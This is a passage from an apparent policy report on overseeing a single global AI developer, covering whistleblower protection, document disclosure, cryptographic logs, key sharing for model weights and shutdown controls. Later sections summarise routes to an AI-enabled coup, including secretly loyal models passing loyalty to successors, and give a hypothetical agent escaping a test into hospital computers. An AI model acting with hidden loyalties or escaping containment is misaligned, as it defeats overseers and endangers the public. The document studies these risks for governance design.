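The UN has strengthened its policy since 2017. If the Ethics Office finds enough initial evidence of retaliation, managers must now prove that they would have taken the same action anyway. The table, based on *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026), shows the results for the UN Secretariat and some smaller bodies.

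| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Initial reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Enough evidence to investigate | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Retaliation confirmed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Enquiries more than doubled in four years, perhaps because retaliation increased or because more people trusted the office. Over the whole period, the office confirmed retaliation 14 times. A second review seems worthwhile, because in 2025 the office's director completed ten reviews of decisions by other UN agencies' ethics offices and overturned four.

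### Three whistleblowers

James Wasserstrom oversaw publicly owned companies for the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported suspicions that senior UN officials had corrupt links with an electricity company. The mission closed his office and did not renew his contract, and UN police detained him, searched his home and put up posters telling guards to keep him out. The UN Ethics Office decided that this was not retaliation.

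A judge at the UN Dispute Tribunal, which had replaced the Administrative Tribunal, disagreed in 2012 and later awarded Wasserstrom $50,000 plus $15,000 in costs. In 2014 the UN's appeals judges cancelled the $50,000, leaving him with only his costs after seven years. The majority held that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which staff cannot challenge in court. Cronin and Afifi credit the 2012 ruling with prompting the UN to revise its policy.

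Anders Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office, had more success. In 2014 he gave French diplomats an internal report in which children described sexual abuse by soldiers in the Central African Republic. Most of the accused were French troops, whom the UN had authorized but did not command. France opened an investigation. In April 2015 the UN suspended Kompass for passing on the report without removing the children's names, but a judge lifted the suspension less than three weeks later.

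An independent panel criticized the UN that December for a "gross institutional failure" to respond to the abuse, and the UN's own investigators cleared Kompass in January 2016. He resigned later that year, saying the officials responsible had faced no consequences. French judges eventually dropped the main case without charging any soldiers. The UN was right to worry about the children's safety, but it had given Kompass no quick and secure way to get the names to prosecutors.

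The third case is harder to judge. In April 2018 an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Leaked documents then showed that two of its inspectors disputed how it had reached this conclusion. Ian Henderson, an engineer, thought two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have pointed away from the Syrian government. Brendan Whelan had complained in 2018 that managers' edits to a draft report misrepresented the evidence.

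Their supporters, who include the organization's former head José Bustani, say it suppressed scientific dissent and should have let the original inspectors discuss the evidence openly. The organization replied that Henderson had played only a minor role, that Whelan had left before most of the analysis, and that both had broken confidentiality rules. In 2023 another of its teams considered and rejected the inspectors' alternative explanation, and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

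That finding makes it less likely that the two inspectors were right about the attack, but it came from the same organization and does not show that managers treated them fairly. An outside scientific panel with access to the whole file could have examined both questions much earlier.

An AI developer should expect many disputes like this one. Its most important warnings might come from engineers who think a test was too easy and whose managers sincerely disagree. Whistleblower policies usually cover misconduct, not honest disagreements about evidence. Nearly a quarter of the personal cases that Cronin and Afifi studied began as disagreements about policy or procedure, and in all of these the employee reported severe retaliation.

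### Nowhere else to work

Under a monopoly, a frontier AI specialist who lost their job could not lawfully be hired to build it anywhere else, whereas a dismissed UN official can look for work at another agency, a government or a charity. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year. If there are competing employers and she needs six months to find a similar job, dismissal costs her $250,000. If the sole developer dismisses her and her next-best job pays $200,000, she loses $300,000 every year.

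The plan for MAGIC by Hausenloy and colleagues would increase this risk. Scientists could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. That could be a reasonable punishment for someone who sells the model weights, but the plan includes no exception for someone who reports a crime. Non-compete clauses would also stop scientists from working on similar AI projects after they left. These clauses seem unnecessary, since the treaty would already ban all other advanced AI development, and they might keep former staff out of legal work on weaker systems.

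Miotti's draft treaty protects people who report dangerous AI development to the country where it takes place or to a "trusted international agency". But the agency the treaty proposes would both enforce the rules and research powerful AI itself. An employee who wanted to report the agency might have to either report it to itself or give its secrets to the host government.

Staff can also act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days. The threat worked partly because another employer was ready to hire them, which would not be true under a monopoly. Employees of a single developer could still go on strike, at least while it needed people to do the work. But OpenAI's staff used their power against the board that was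 supposed to supervise the chief executive, so collective action will not always strengthen oversight.

### What protects AI workers now?

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned this policy in May 2024 after press reports. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

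California and the EU have since given whistleblowers some legal protection. California's protections are part of its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. In August 2026, the EU extended its existing whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
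| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | State and federal authorities, and certain people inside the company | The company, public authorities and sometimes the public |
| What the employer must prove | That it would have acted the same way without the report | That it had other good reasons for its action |

California's law covers fewer people than the EU's rules, since an engineer outside the safety team might not qualify. But it allows reports of a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no other rule, while the EU's rules require a suspected breach. The EU's rules also leave national laws on classified information in place, which could exclude much of a secret AI project's work. Neither would necessarily bind an international body.

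### What a protected channel would need

Staff need a legal way to give secrets to someone outside the developer. The independent inspectorate would be a natural choice, because its members would already have clearance and the expertise to judge a technical claim. Paul van Buitenen took his evidence about the European Commission to a parliament, but most members of an AI assembly could not safely receive model weights or details of a security flaw. The inspectorate could investigate and then tell the assembly what it found.

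The director must not be able to block a report. In August 2019 an American intelligence official complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not pass it to Congress, although the law appeared to require it. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and Congress received it in late September. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. An AI inspectorate would need the right to contact the council and the court directly, and its head would need secure tenure.

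The channel should also accept honest disagreements about safety. For instance, if two qualified employees dispute a test result in writing, the inspectorate could be required to review the result before the developer releases the model. This rule would cause some unnecessary delays, and a few employees might use it to block projects they disliked. A deadline of a week or two for the review would limit both problems.

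A judge should be able to put a dismissal on hold within days, as one did with Kompass's suspension. The UN's tribunal generally cannot put a dismissal on hold while it hears the main case, when a whistleblower most needs an income and access to evidence. An employee of the AI developer could stay on full pay during the case but lose access to the model weights, in case the developer's security concerns are real.

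Finally, a tribunal needs the power to give people their jobs back, and the developer should not be able to pay compensation instead. Under a limit like the one the General Assembly adopted in 1953, the developer could remove an engineer who earned $500,000 for $1 million, one millionth of the cost of a $1 trillion project. Some whistleblowers would not want to return to managers who had tried to dismiss them, so the charter could give them the right to move to the inspectorate at the same salary and continue their careers in frontier AI there.

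These protections should be in place before the developer hires anyone. Member states could withhold money to press for them later, but this would have little effect if the developer could live on its own revenue. Member states might also not use this pressure. A US law lets the government withhold 15% of its contributions from international bodies with poor whistleblower protection, but the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017) criticizes the United States for having done so only once.

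## How much can the public be told?

If an employee reports a hidden safety failure to the inspectorate, inspectors, judges and council members could all lawfully learn about it without the public being told. Voters could not then judge the failure. But the developer could not publish everything, because a description of its security would help people steal the model weights, and a full record of how a model helped design a pathogen might contain part of the design.

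Secrecy can also protect the institution from embarrassment. Suppose engineers rush a safety test and release a model that gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. The test record is dangerous because it contains the advice, and embarrassing because it shows they rushed. A director who controls publication can cite the danger to justify withholding the record, even if he is mainly worried about embarrassment.

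Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large secrets can be kept, since the US military maintained strict secrecy from 1942 to 1946 while employing about 130,000 people at the project's peak. But the secrecy worked better against American overseers than against a foreign rival. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, told Moscow a great deal about the bomb. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate investigation of wartime spending, learned what the project was for only when he became president in April 1945, years after Stalin had found out.

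### A legal right to documents

The EU has a well-developed system for deciding what the public may see. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), any EU citizen or resident can request any document held by the Parliament, the Council or the Commission, without giving a reason. The institution has 15 working days to release it or explain its refusal. If it refuses, the applicant has another 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the applicant can sue or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration but cannot order a release. Failure to reply in time counts as a refusal, so the applicant can still go to court if the institution never answers.

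The exceptions differ in whether a strong public interest can override them.

| What release would harm | Can an overriding public interest justify release? |
|---|---|
| Public security, defense, international relations, economic policy or privacy | No |
| Commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or inspections and audits | Yes |
| An institution's internal decision-making, if the harm is serious | Yes |

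If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. Most exceptions expire after 30 years at the latest.

Stricter rules apply to documents classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Only officials with clearance can handle requests for them, and whoever produced a document must consent before it can be released or even listed in the public register, so people may not know an unlisted document exists.

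An AI developer that copied these rules could keep most of its safety records secret, because nearly everything important about a frontier model affects public security. In the nerve-agent example, the public has a very strong interest in knowing that the developer released the model anyway, but a court could not weigh that interest against the danger of disclosure. It could at most order the developer to disclose any harmless parts. An AI charter should let judges weigh both, and should require a numbered public entry for every secret document, even if it gives only a date and a general reason for secrecy.

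The EU's system also works less well in practice than on paper. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* reports Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho's complaints that institutions apply exceptions too broadly, give vague reasons, and sometimes miss deadlines by months or years. In two cases about digital regulation, the Council released the documents too late for them to be useful in public debate. In October 2026, 15 media organizations complained that redactions often left released documents almost meaningless, according to Anews' *Media groups urge EU Commission transparency as Gaza documents probe unfolds* (2026). Journalists say more about refusals than about requests that went smoothly, but the Ombudswoman has less reason to exaggerate.

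One of her cases closely resembles a dispute over safety tests. The social media platform X had sent the Commission a report on the risks of its service, and the Commission refused even to assess whether it could release the report, citing a general presumption that such reports were confidential. Anjinho rejected this because EU law requires X's report to become public eventually and the Commission could withhold only the reasonably sensitive parts, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*. An AI developer should likewise have to justify each redaction in a test report rather than just declare all test reports secret.

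### Turco and the legal advice

In October 2002 Maurizio Turco, an Italian member of the European Parliament, asked the Council of the European Union to release its lawyers' opinion on a proposed law about the reception of asylum seekers. The Council released only the opening paragraph, arguing that publishing the rest could make people doubt whether the law was valid (European Court of Justice, *Sweden and Turco v. Council of the European Union*, 2008). A lower court agreed with the Council, so Turco and the Swedish government appealed.

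They won in July 2008. The judges set out a test with three stages, which the European Court of Justice's press release on the ruling (2008) summarizes:

1. The Council must check that the document really contains legal advice, whatever its title.
2. It must identify a foreseeable risk that release would make it harder to get frank advice. A hypothetical risk is not enough.
3. It must ask whether a public interest outweighs that risk. Openness about how laws are made can be such an interest.

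In Turco, the Court held that the Council must in principle publish legal advice on new laws, with exceptions for especially sensitive or wide-ranging opinions. It rejected the argument that publication would create doubts about whether a law was valid, because openness about such doubts is part of what makes a law legitimate. By the same reasoning, the risk of undermining confidence in a model would be a poor reason for an AI developer to keep its engineers' disagreements secret.

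Stanley, in *European briefing*, called the ruling unrealistic and said it greatly reduced the protection for legal advice. He has a point, since lawyers who expect publication may raise their doubts by phone rather than in writing. Turco did get the opinion, according to Statewatch's *eu access to documents council capitulates*, but the asylum law had already passed in January 2003. The ruling concerns legislation, so institutions can still withhold much other legal advice. *Secrecy Tracker*, by Maggiore, Schumann and colleagues, reports that the Commission refused to publish its lawyers' note on an International Court of Justice opinion about Israel, even after a complaint to the Ombudsman.

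### Messages that nobody could find

The text messages behind the July 2025 censure motion against Ursula von der Leyen had already led to a court case. Matina Stevi, a New York Times journalist, had asked the Commission for all of von der Leyen's messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, from January 2021 to May 2022. The Commission replied that it held none.

EU courts normally presume that such a statement is true, but an applicant can rebut it with evidence. Stevi could do so because Bourla and von der Leyen had both talked about their contacts in interviews, according to Courthouse News. The General Court of the European Union annulled the refusal in its *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025). It held that the Commission had to explain credibly why it could not find the messages. The Commission had not said where it had searched, or whether someone had deleted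 the messages or replaced the phone.

The Commission did not appeal before the deadline, as Eccles (2025) reported. It then sent the newspaper a written explanation, but not the messages, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Pfizergate*. Even if a court annuls a poorly justified refusal, it cannot recover a record that no longer exists.

In a later case, a sensible security measure had the same effect. In January 2024 a journalist asked for a message that President Emmanuel Macron had sent von der Leyen about the Mercosur trade agreement. The Commission answered in 2025 that her phone had deleted it automatically. She had turned on disappearing messages under security guidelines from 2022, and the Commission did not think the message was important enough to archive, as Euronews reported.

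The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to retain text messages sent by heads of state* (2026) found that von der Leyen's office had left a request for a text message untouched for 15 months. Investigators could not establish whether the message had disappeared before or after the request arrived. The Ombudswoman recommended that the Commission keep any requested document until the case is over, so that someone independent can check a refusal. An AI developer would need a stricter rule that made it keep training logs and old models even if nobody had requested them, because these would be its most important records and outsiders would not know to ask for them.

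### Who decides what stays secret?

The World Bank, by contrast, has since 2010 released any information it holds unless one of ten exceptions applies. If it refuses a request, the requester can appeal to an internal committee and then to three outside experts. But the experts consider only whether the Bank broke its policy, and cannot order a release just because the public interest requires it.

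The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons keep inspection information confidential by default, because states would be less willing to admit inspectors who might publish what they saw. The IAEA can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if its board and that country agree. The chemical weapons organization has a commission to settle certain disputes about leaks, but no comparable body for outsiders who think it keeps too much secret. These rules make sense for information that belongs to the inspected states. A single AI developer's secrets would mostly be its own, so it would have less reason to adopt similar rules.

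Secrecy can accumulate under the rules of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. When its research produces information whose disclosure could harm a member's defense, the members have three months to say which of four security grades they want. The highest grade any member requests applies, and lowering it later takes a unanimous vote. One member of an AI project could use such a rule to hide an embarrassing result indefinitely. A safer rule would let one member keep information secret for a month, but require a judge's approval after that.

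CERN's founding treaty requires its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available" and bars it from military work. The two rules are compatible because physicists can safely publish nearly everything they learn about particles. A proposed "CERN for AI" could adopt the same duty to publish for research on understanding and testing models, but a frontier developer could not safely publish everything it learned.

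### The bird-flu papers

The best-known attempt to withhold hazardous science was in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

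The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the panel unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government was supposed to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

Officials could not find a quick way to do this, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information laws. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu researchers, who favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. The panel met again in March to review revised versions. Fouchier had made clearer that ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died, and the panel heard new evidence that the results could help health authorities recognize dangerous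 strains. The members voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by June.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favor publication. Supporters of the research still say that laboratories can look for the published mutations in samples from birds and people. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch reply that few places test enough samples for this to help much, and that a mutation may behave differently in another strain. They consider the benefit too small to justify the risk of an accident or misuse. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because the main worry is a rare catastrophe.

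The panel changed its advice partly because it had no practical way to share the details with only the right people. An AI developer should therefore decide, before it has any hazardous findings, who may receive them. The panel also could not hide that the experiment had worked, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011. If an AI developer announces that its model can do something dangerous, others learn that it is possible, though fewer people could copy it if the developer had an effective monopoly.

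Both reviews depended on people who had not done the research. The 12–6 split showed the public that the second decision was much closer than the first. A single AI developer would also need outside reviewers, and its charter should require them to publish their votes.

### What AI companies reveal

AI companies already publish some alarming findings without the dangerous details. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with only the internet. It did not publish the plans. Outsiders can use the figure to debate the risk without helping anyone make a weapon, though they cannot check how Anthropic graded the plans.

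The outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 can publish some of what they find, but OpenAI does not let Transluce report on models used only within OpenAI. This is a serious gap because a developer's most capable model may be one the public has never used, and a single global developer might keep such a model internal for years.

*Report* explains that the incident registry 400 scientists called for in October would eventually become public. Publication needs a deadline, especially with a sole developer, because there are no rivals whose openness could make its silence look suspicious.

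### A disclosure schedule

A group of advisers to the European Commission has proposed that officials classify information when they create it and publish it by default unless it is highly sensitive or personal, according to RTP's *Organizações de media pedem que Bruxelas deixe de bloquear acesso a documentos*. The schedule below applies this idea to a single AI developer, with illustrative deadlines.

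| Information | Who sees it first | When the public sees it | Who rules on disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council votes | All member governments, at once | Each country's vote within a day, its reasons within a month | The court |
| Budgets | Council, assembly and auditors | Totals every quarter, spending and computing power by project after a year | The auditors, then the court |
| Model specification | Council and inspectors, before approval | When the model goes into use, except for numbered paragraphs that a judge agrees to withhold | The court |
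| Safety test results | Inspectors, as each test finishes | Scores, pass marks and number of runs before release; for internal models, within a month of first use | The inspectorate, then the court |
| Incident reports | Victims, inspectors and council, within a day | A short notice within a week, a full report within 90 days | The inspectorate, then the court |
| Attack details | Inspectors and anyone who can fix the flaw, at once | Once they are no longer dangerous, with a review every year | The inspectorate, then the court |
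| Model weights | A few staff; inspectors test the model on the developer's computers | Only if a large majority of the council votes to release them | The council on release, the court on inspectors' access |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The hospital, the software's maker, the inspectors and the council hear about it within a day. Within a week the public learns that an agent reached an outside system, whether it harmed anyone, and whether the developer has stopped similar tests. The software's maker gets time to fix the flaw before the full report appears. Google's security researchers normally give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. If many hospitals have not installed the fix when the report is due, it can leave out how to repeat the attack and still explain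 why the agent escaped.

The inspectorate should not make the final decision about what to publish, because it could have its own mistakes to hide. If inspectors approved a model that later caused an accident, they might want to keep their test results secret too. The court could review the disputed material in closed session, as it would with secret evidence in any other case.

Disputed information should stay secret until the dispute is resolved, because a court can order a release later but cannot undo one. This gives the developer a reason to dispute every disclosure, so the court would need short deadlines and the power to fine managers who repeatedly made baseless claims.

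Petropoulos and colleagues take a less restrictive approach to model weights. The institution they propose would publish the weights of its early models, license those of riskier ones to qualified companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them without receiving a copy. A global developer could also publish the weights of its older models, but it could not take them back if someone later found a dangerous use for them.

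### Committees that can see secrets

Lawmakers with security clearance can examine some material that the public cannot. The nine members of Parliament on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee see classified material, but the prime minister can have passages removed from the committee's reports. In October 2019 the committee sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference. He had not cleared it for publication when Parliament dissolved for the December election, and it did not appear until July 2020. An AI assembly's committee should be able to ask the court for permission to publish, rather than needing the director's consent.

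Lawmakers with clearance can still lack the knowledge to understand what they see. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, a senior member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, received a briefing on a secret surveillance program but could not discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the program. Members of an AI committee would need technical advisers with the same clearance.

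A committee cannot guarantee that its members are independent or that they keep secrets. If the developer or the host country grants clearance, it can keep out critics by calling them security risks. But a worldwide assembly would include people whose governments might order them to pass on what they learned. A panel from several countries could decide who gets clearance, with an appeal to the court. The committee could see test results without receiving the model's weights or working attack code.

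### Delayed release

Some information is dangerous for only a few months, so the developer can publish it later. A delay also lets officials speak frankly. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Economists compared meetings before and after members learned of this policy. They found that less experienced members came better prepared but became more reluctant to challenge others. An AI council could publish its votes immediately and transcripts of its discussions after a year or two.

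Five years would be too long to keep most AI decisions secret, let alone 30. By then the director might have left and the model might have trained several successors. Every secret document should have an expiry date, and the developer should have to give new reasons to extend it. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee has called for independent oversight of classification (Prompt Media, *Vor avea europenii acces direct la documentele UE?*, 2026), and the same overseers could review these extensions. But delay cannot make everything safe to publish, because instructions for making a pathogen may be just as dangerous in 50 years. It also cannot guarantee that the developer will keep the document or leave it unaltered.

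### Fingerprints for secret documents

Rockefeller put a copy of his letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, so that he could later prove what he had written. Cryptography offers a version of this that does not require anyone to trust the person holding the envelope. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which has 64 characters under the common SHA-256 standard. Changing even one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The developer could use it as follows:

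1. It adds a long random number to a secret document and calculates the fingerprint of the result.
2. It publishes the fingerprint in a numbered, dated public log.
3. When the secrecy expires, it releases the document and the random number.
4. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the log.

The random number prevents guessing. If nine council members can each vote yes, no or abstain, there are only 19,683 possible results. Without the random number, an outsider who knew the format of the record could calculate the fingerprint of each result in a fraction of a second and find the match.

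The developer should make a separate fingerprint for each paragraph of a document, each with its own random number, so that outsiders can check a redacted version. A single fingerprint for the whole document would not help them, because removing a paragraph changes the fingerprint. The developer could also publish a fingerprint of each model's weights, so that inspectors with access to its servers could confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested.

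A matching fingerprint proves only that a document has not changed since the developer logged it. The document may have been false from the start, or the developer may have logged two versions and released the more flattering one. The developer could also delete the file, leaving a fingerprint with nothing to match. Stevi had to use interviews to prove that von der Leyen's messages had existed. A log entry would have made that easier but would not have recovered the messages. The inspectorate should therefore hold a copy of every logged document except the weights, and check a random sample against the developer's other records.

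## What changes when the body being checked has the most capable AI?

Most of the checks described so far depend on people who can refuse or report a director's orders. These checks would weaken if the developer's AI could do those people's work.

### What older checks relied on

Leaders have needed many people's cooperation even to act in secret. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons program that broke a treaty it had signed. Western governments badly underestimated the program until scientists defected and described it. A program staffed by AI systems would have far fewer people who could defect.

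Overseers have also been able to hire experts about as skilled as the people they oversee. The European Court of Auditors, for example, can recruit accountants who understand the Commission's books. But if the best tool for analyzing a new AI model is another new AI model, the developer will have that tool before its overseers do. AI companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast.

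Finally, states have had superior force. Swiss police could arrest football officials in Zurich because FIFA has no armed force to resist them. This advantage would probably last longest, since data centers are large, fixed buildings that need a lot of electricity. But a developer with a big enough lead in hacking or weapons design might eventually threaten it too.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country, including an established democracy, using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It describes three ways this could happen, which could reinforce one another.

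An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, putting that leader's instructions above everything else. This could happen without a plot if, for example, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. At an AI developer, systems that replaced senior engineers might follow any instruction that was not clearly illegal, including one to tamper with the next model.

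**Hidden loyalty.** An AI system appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. It could spread as follows:

1. The director replaces engineers with obedient AI systems.
2. The director orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. That generation helps to build later ones and passes the loyalty on.
4. Governments and armies adopt the later systems, which pass their safety tests.

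An army that inspected a system carefully before buying it would be looking several generations too late.

The developer might withhold its most dangerous capabilities from nearly everyone for security reasons but exempt its own leaders. Those leaders could then use AI that nobody else has to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military systems. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

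Davidson and colleagues think a single project would make all this more likely. No other developer's AI could check for hidden loyalties, and every government would depend on one supplier. They recommend against centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Their argument mostly concerns a coup within one country. The director of an international developer would have to overcome several governments, which is harder. But the plotter could be a head of state. In MacAskill's plan, an American president who wanted to seize the project would already command an army, and half the data centers would be on American soil.

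### How much of this is happening?

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that the model can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously. Anthropic based the figure on its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The figure does not mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers.

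About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked over a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and humans received about 50 of them. Software therefore already does nearly all of the supervision, and few people would be able to notice if a director secretly changed that software.

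In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

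If capabilities advance twice as fast, governments that meet yearly have twice as much to catch up on at each meeting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* therefore proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, and whenever effective computing power (which accounts for better algorithms) grows by a set amount or a model shows a listed capability.

There is also evidence that AI can change people's minds. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also made the models less accurate. A council member with independent advisers would probably be harder to persuade than a survey participant. Still, a developer could train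 a model to argue for the developer's proposals, and council members might not know.

The clearest evidence on hacking is the July attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI's agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. This falls far short of taking over an army, but it means overseers cannot assume a developer's internal records are safe from its AI.

### Why ordinary checks might still work

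Progress may be slow enough for institutions to adapt. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains that new capabilities usually take time to have large effects, because organizations have to change their procedures, train staff and connect new software to old systems. A director with automated researchers would also still need people to guard the buildings, repair the power supply and make the chips.

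Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI progress stalls, perhaps because of energy or chip shortages, but considers this unlikely. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. As long as it remains one, reviewers can still refuse to approve a change.

Capabilities may also spread too widely for anyone to have exclusive access. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) rates models by which answers people prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, OpenAI's scored 1,481, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's scored 1,424. On the chess-style scale these ratings use, those gaps mean people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

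These ratings cover released models and everyday questions, so they could miss a large lead in hacking or in a model that a company uses only internally. More importantly, having a single developer would end this competition by design. Someone who expects AI to stay safe because many companies have it should probably oppose a monopoly.

Slow progress is a better reason for optimism about a monopoly, since it would give overseers time to learn. But nobody knows how much time they would have, and a director who already had the most capable AI could resist new safeguards. The founders would therefore need to install safeguards before knowing whether the skeptics were right. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists. Even safeguards that a determined leader could eventually remove may therefore help, by denying opportunists the chance.

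### Dividing the key to the weights

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and distribute parts among the nine founding countries. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders, or six countries, to agree, so any four could block it. The United States could not decrypt the weights alone or stop the other eight from doing so.

One suitable method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, a large number, and divides the key into nine shares. If two shares were enough to recover the key, the key would be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each founder would get a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so one founder's share reveals nothing about the key, but two points fix the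 line. To require six shares, the developer uses a curve that takes six points to fix, so five founders who pooled their shares would know nothing about the key.

Splitting the key among the founding governments would stop one country from using a stolen copy of the encrypted file. But the founders would have to trust whoever created the key to delete the original, and trust one another to guard their shares. Six governments could still conspire to open the model. And if four lost their shares or refused to use them, nobody could open it, including the inspectors.

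The rule that four founders can block decryption loses most of its effect once a usable copy is running. Computers cannot yet run a large model at a practical speed with its weights encrypted throughout, so they have to decrypt them. Suppose six founders approve a model on Monday, and one of them changes its mind on Tuesday. Four founders now object, but the model is already running, and withholding their shares of the key cannot lock it again. Whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the weights, retrain the model or use it to build a successor. Training has the same problem, because the developer works with usable weights for weeks or months before there is a finished model to encrypt.

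A partial solution is to use chips that decrypt the weights only inside a protected area and need new permission every day. Four founders could then stop a running model by refusing to renew the permission. But everyone would have to trust the chips' designers and anyone with physical access to the chips. Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly broken this kind of protection, and the host country would have the best opportunity to try.

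### Shutdown controls

The kill switches in Forethought's plan are meant to protect the other founders if the United States seizes the data centers after the project has built AGI. They could stop a model that is already running, which the divided key could not.

However, a government ready to seize a data center would probably disconnect the switch first. The machines could instead stop automatically when they lost contact with the other founders. That would be harder to evade, but a broken cable or a hacker could shut down AI that hospitals relied on. Separate switches for training and everyday services would reduce the damage, and leaders might be more willing to use a switch that did not hurt their own economies.

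The founders would have to test the switches regularly and trust the engineers who installed them. Even a perfect switch works only on the computers connected to it. If someone had already copied the weights to a secret data center, turning off the official computers would leave the thief with the only working copy.

### Logs that leaders cannot alter

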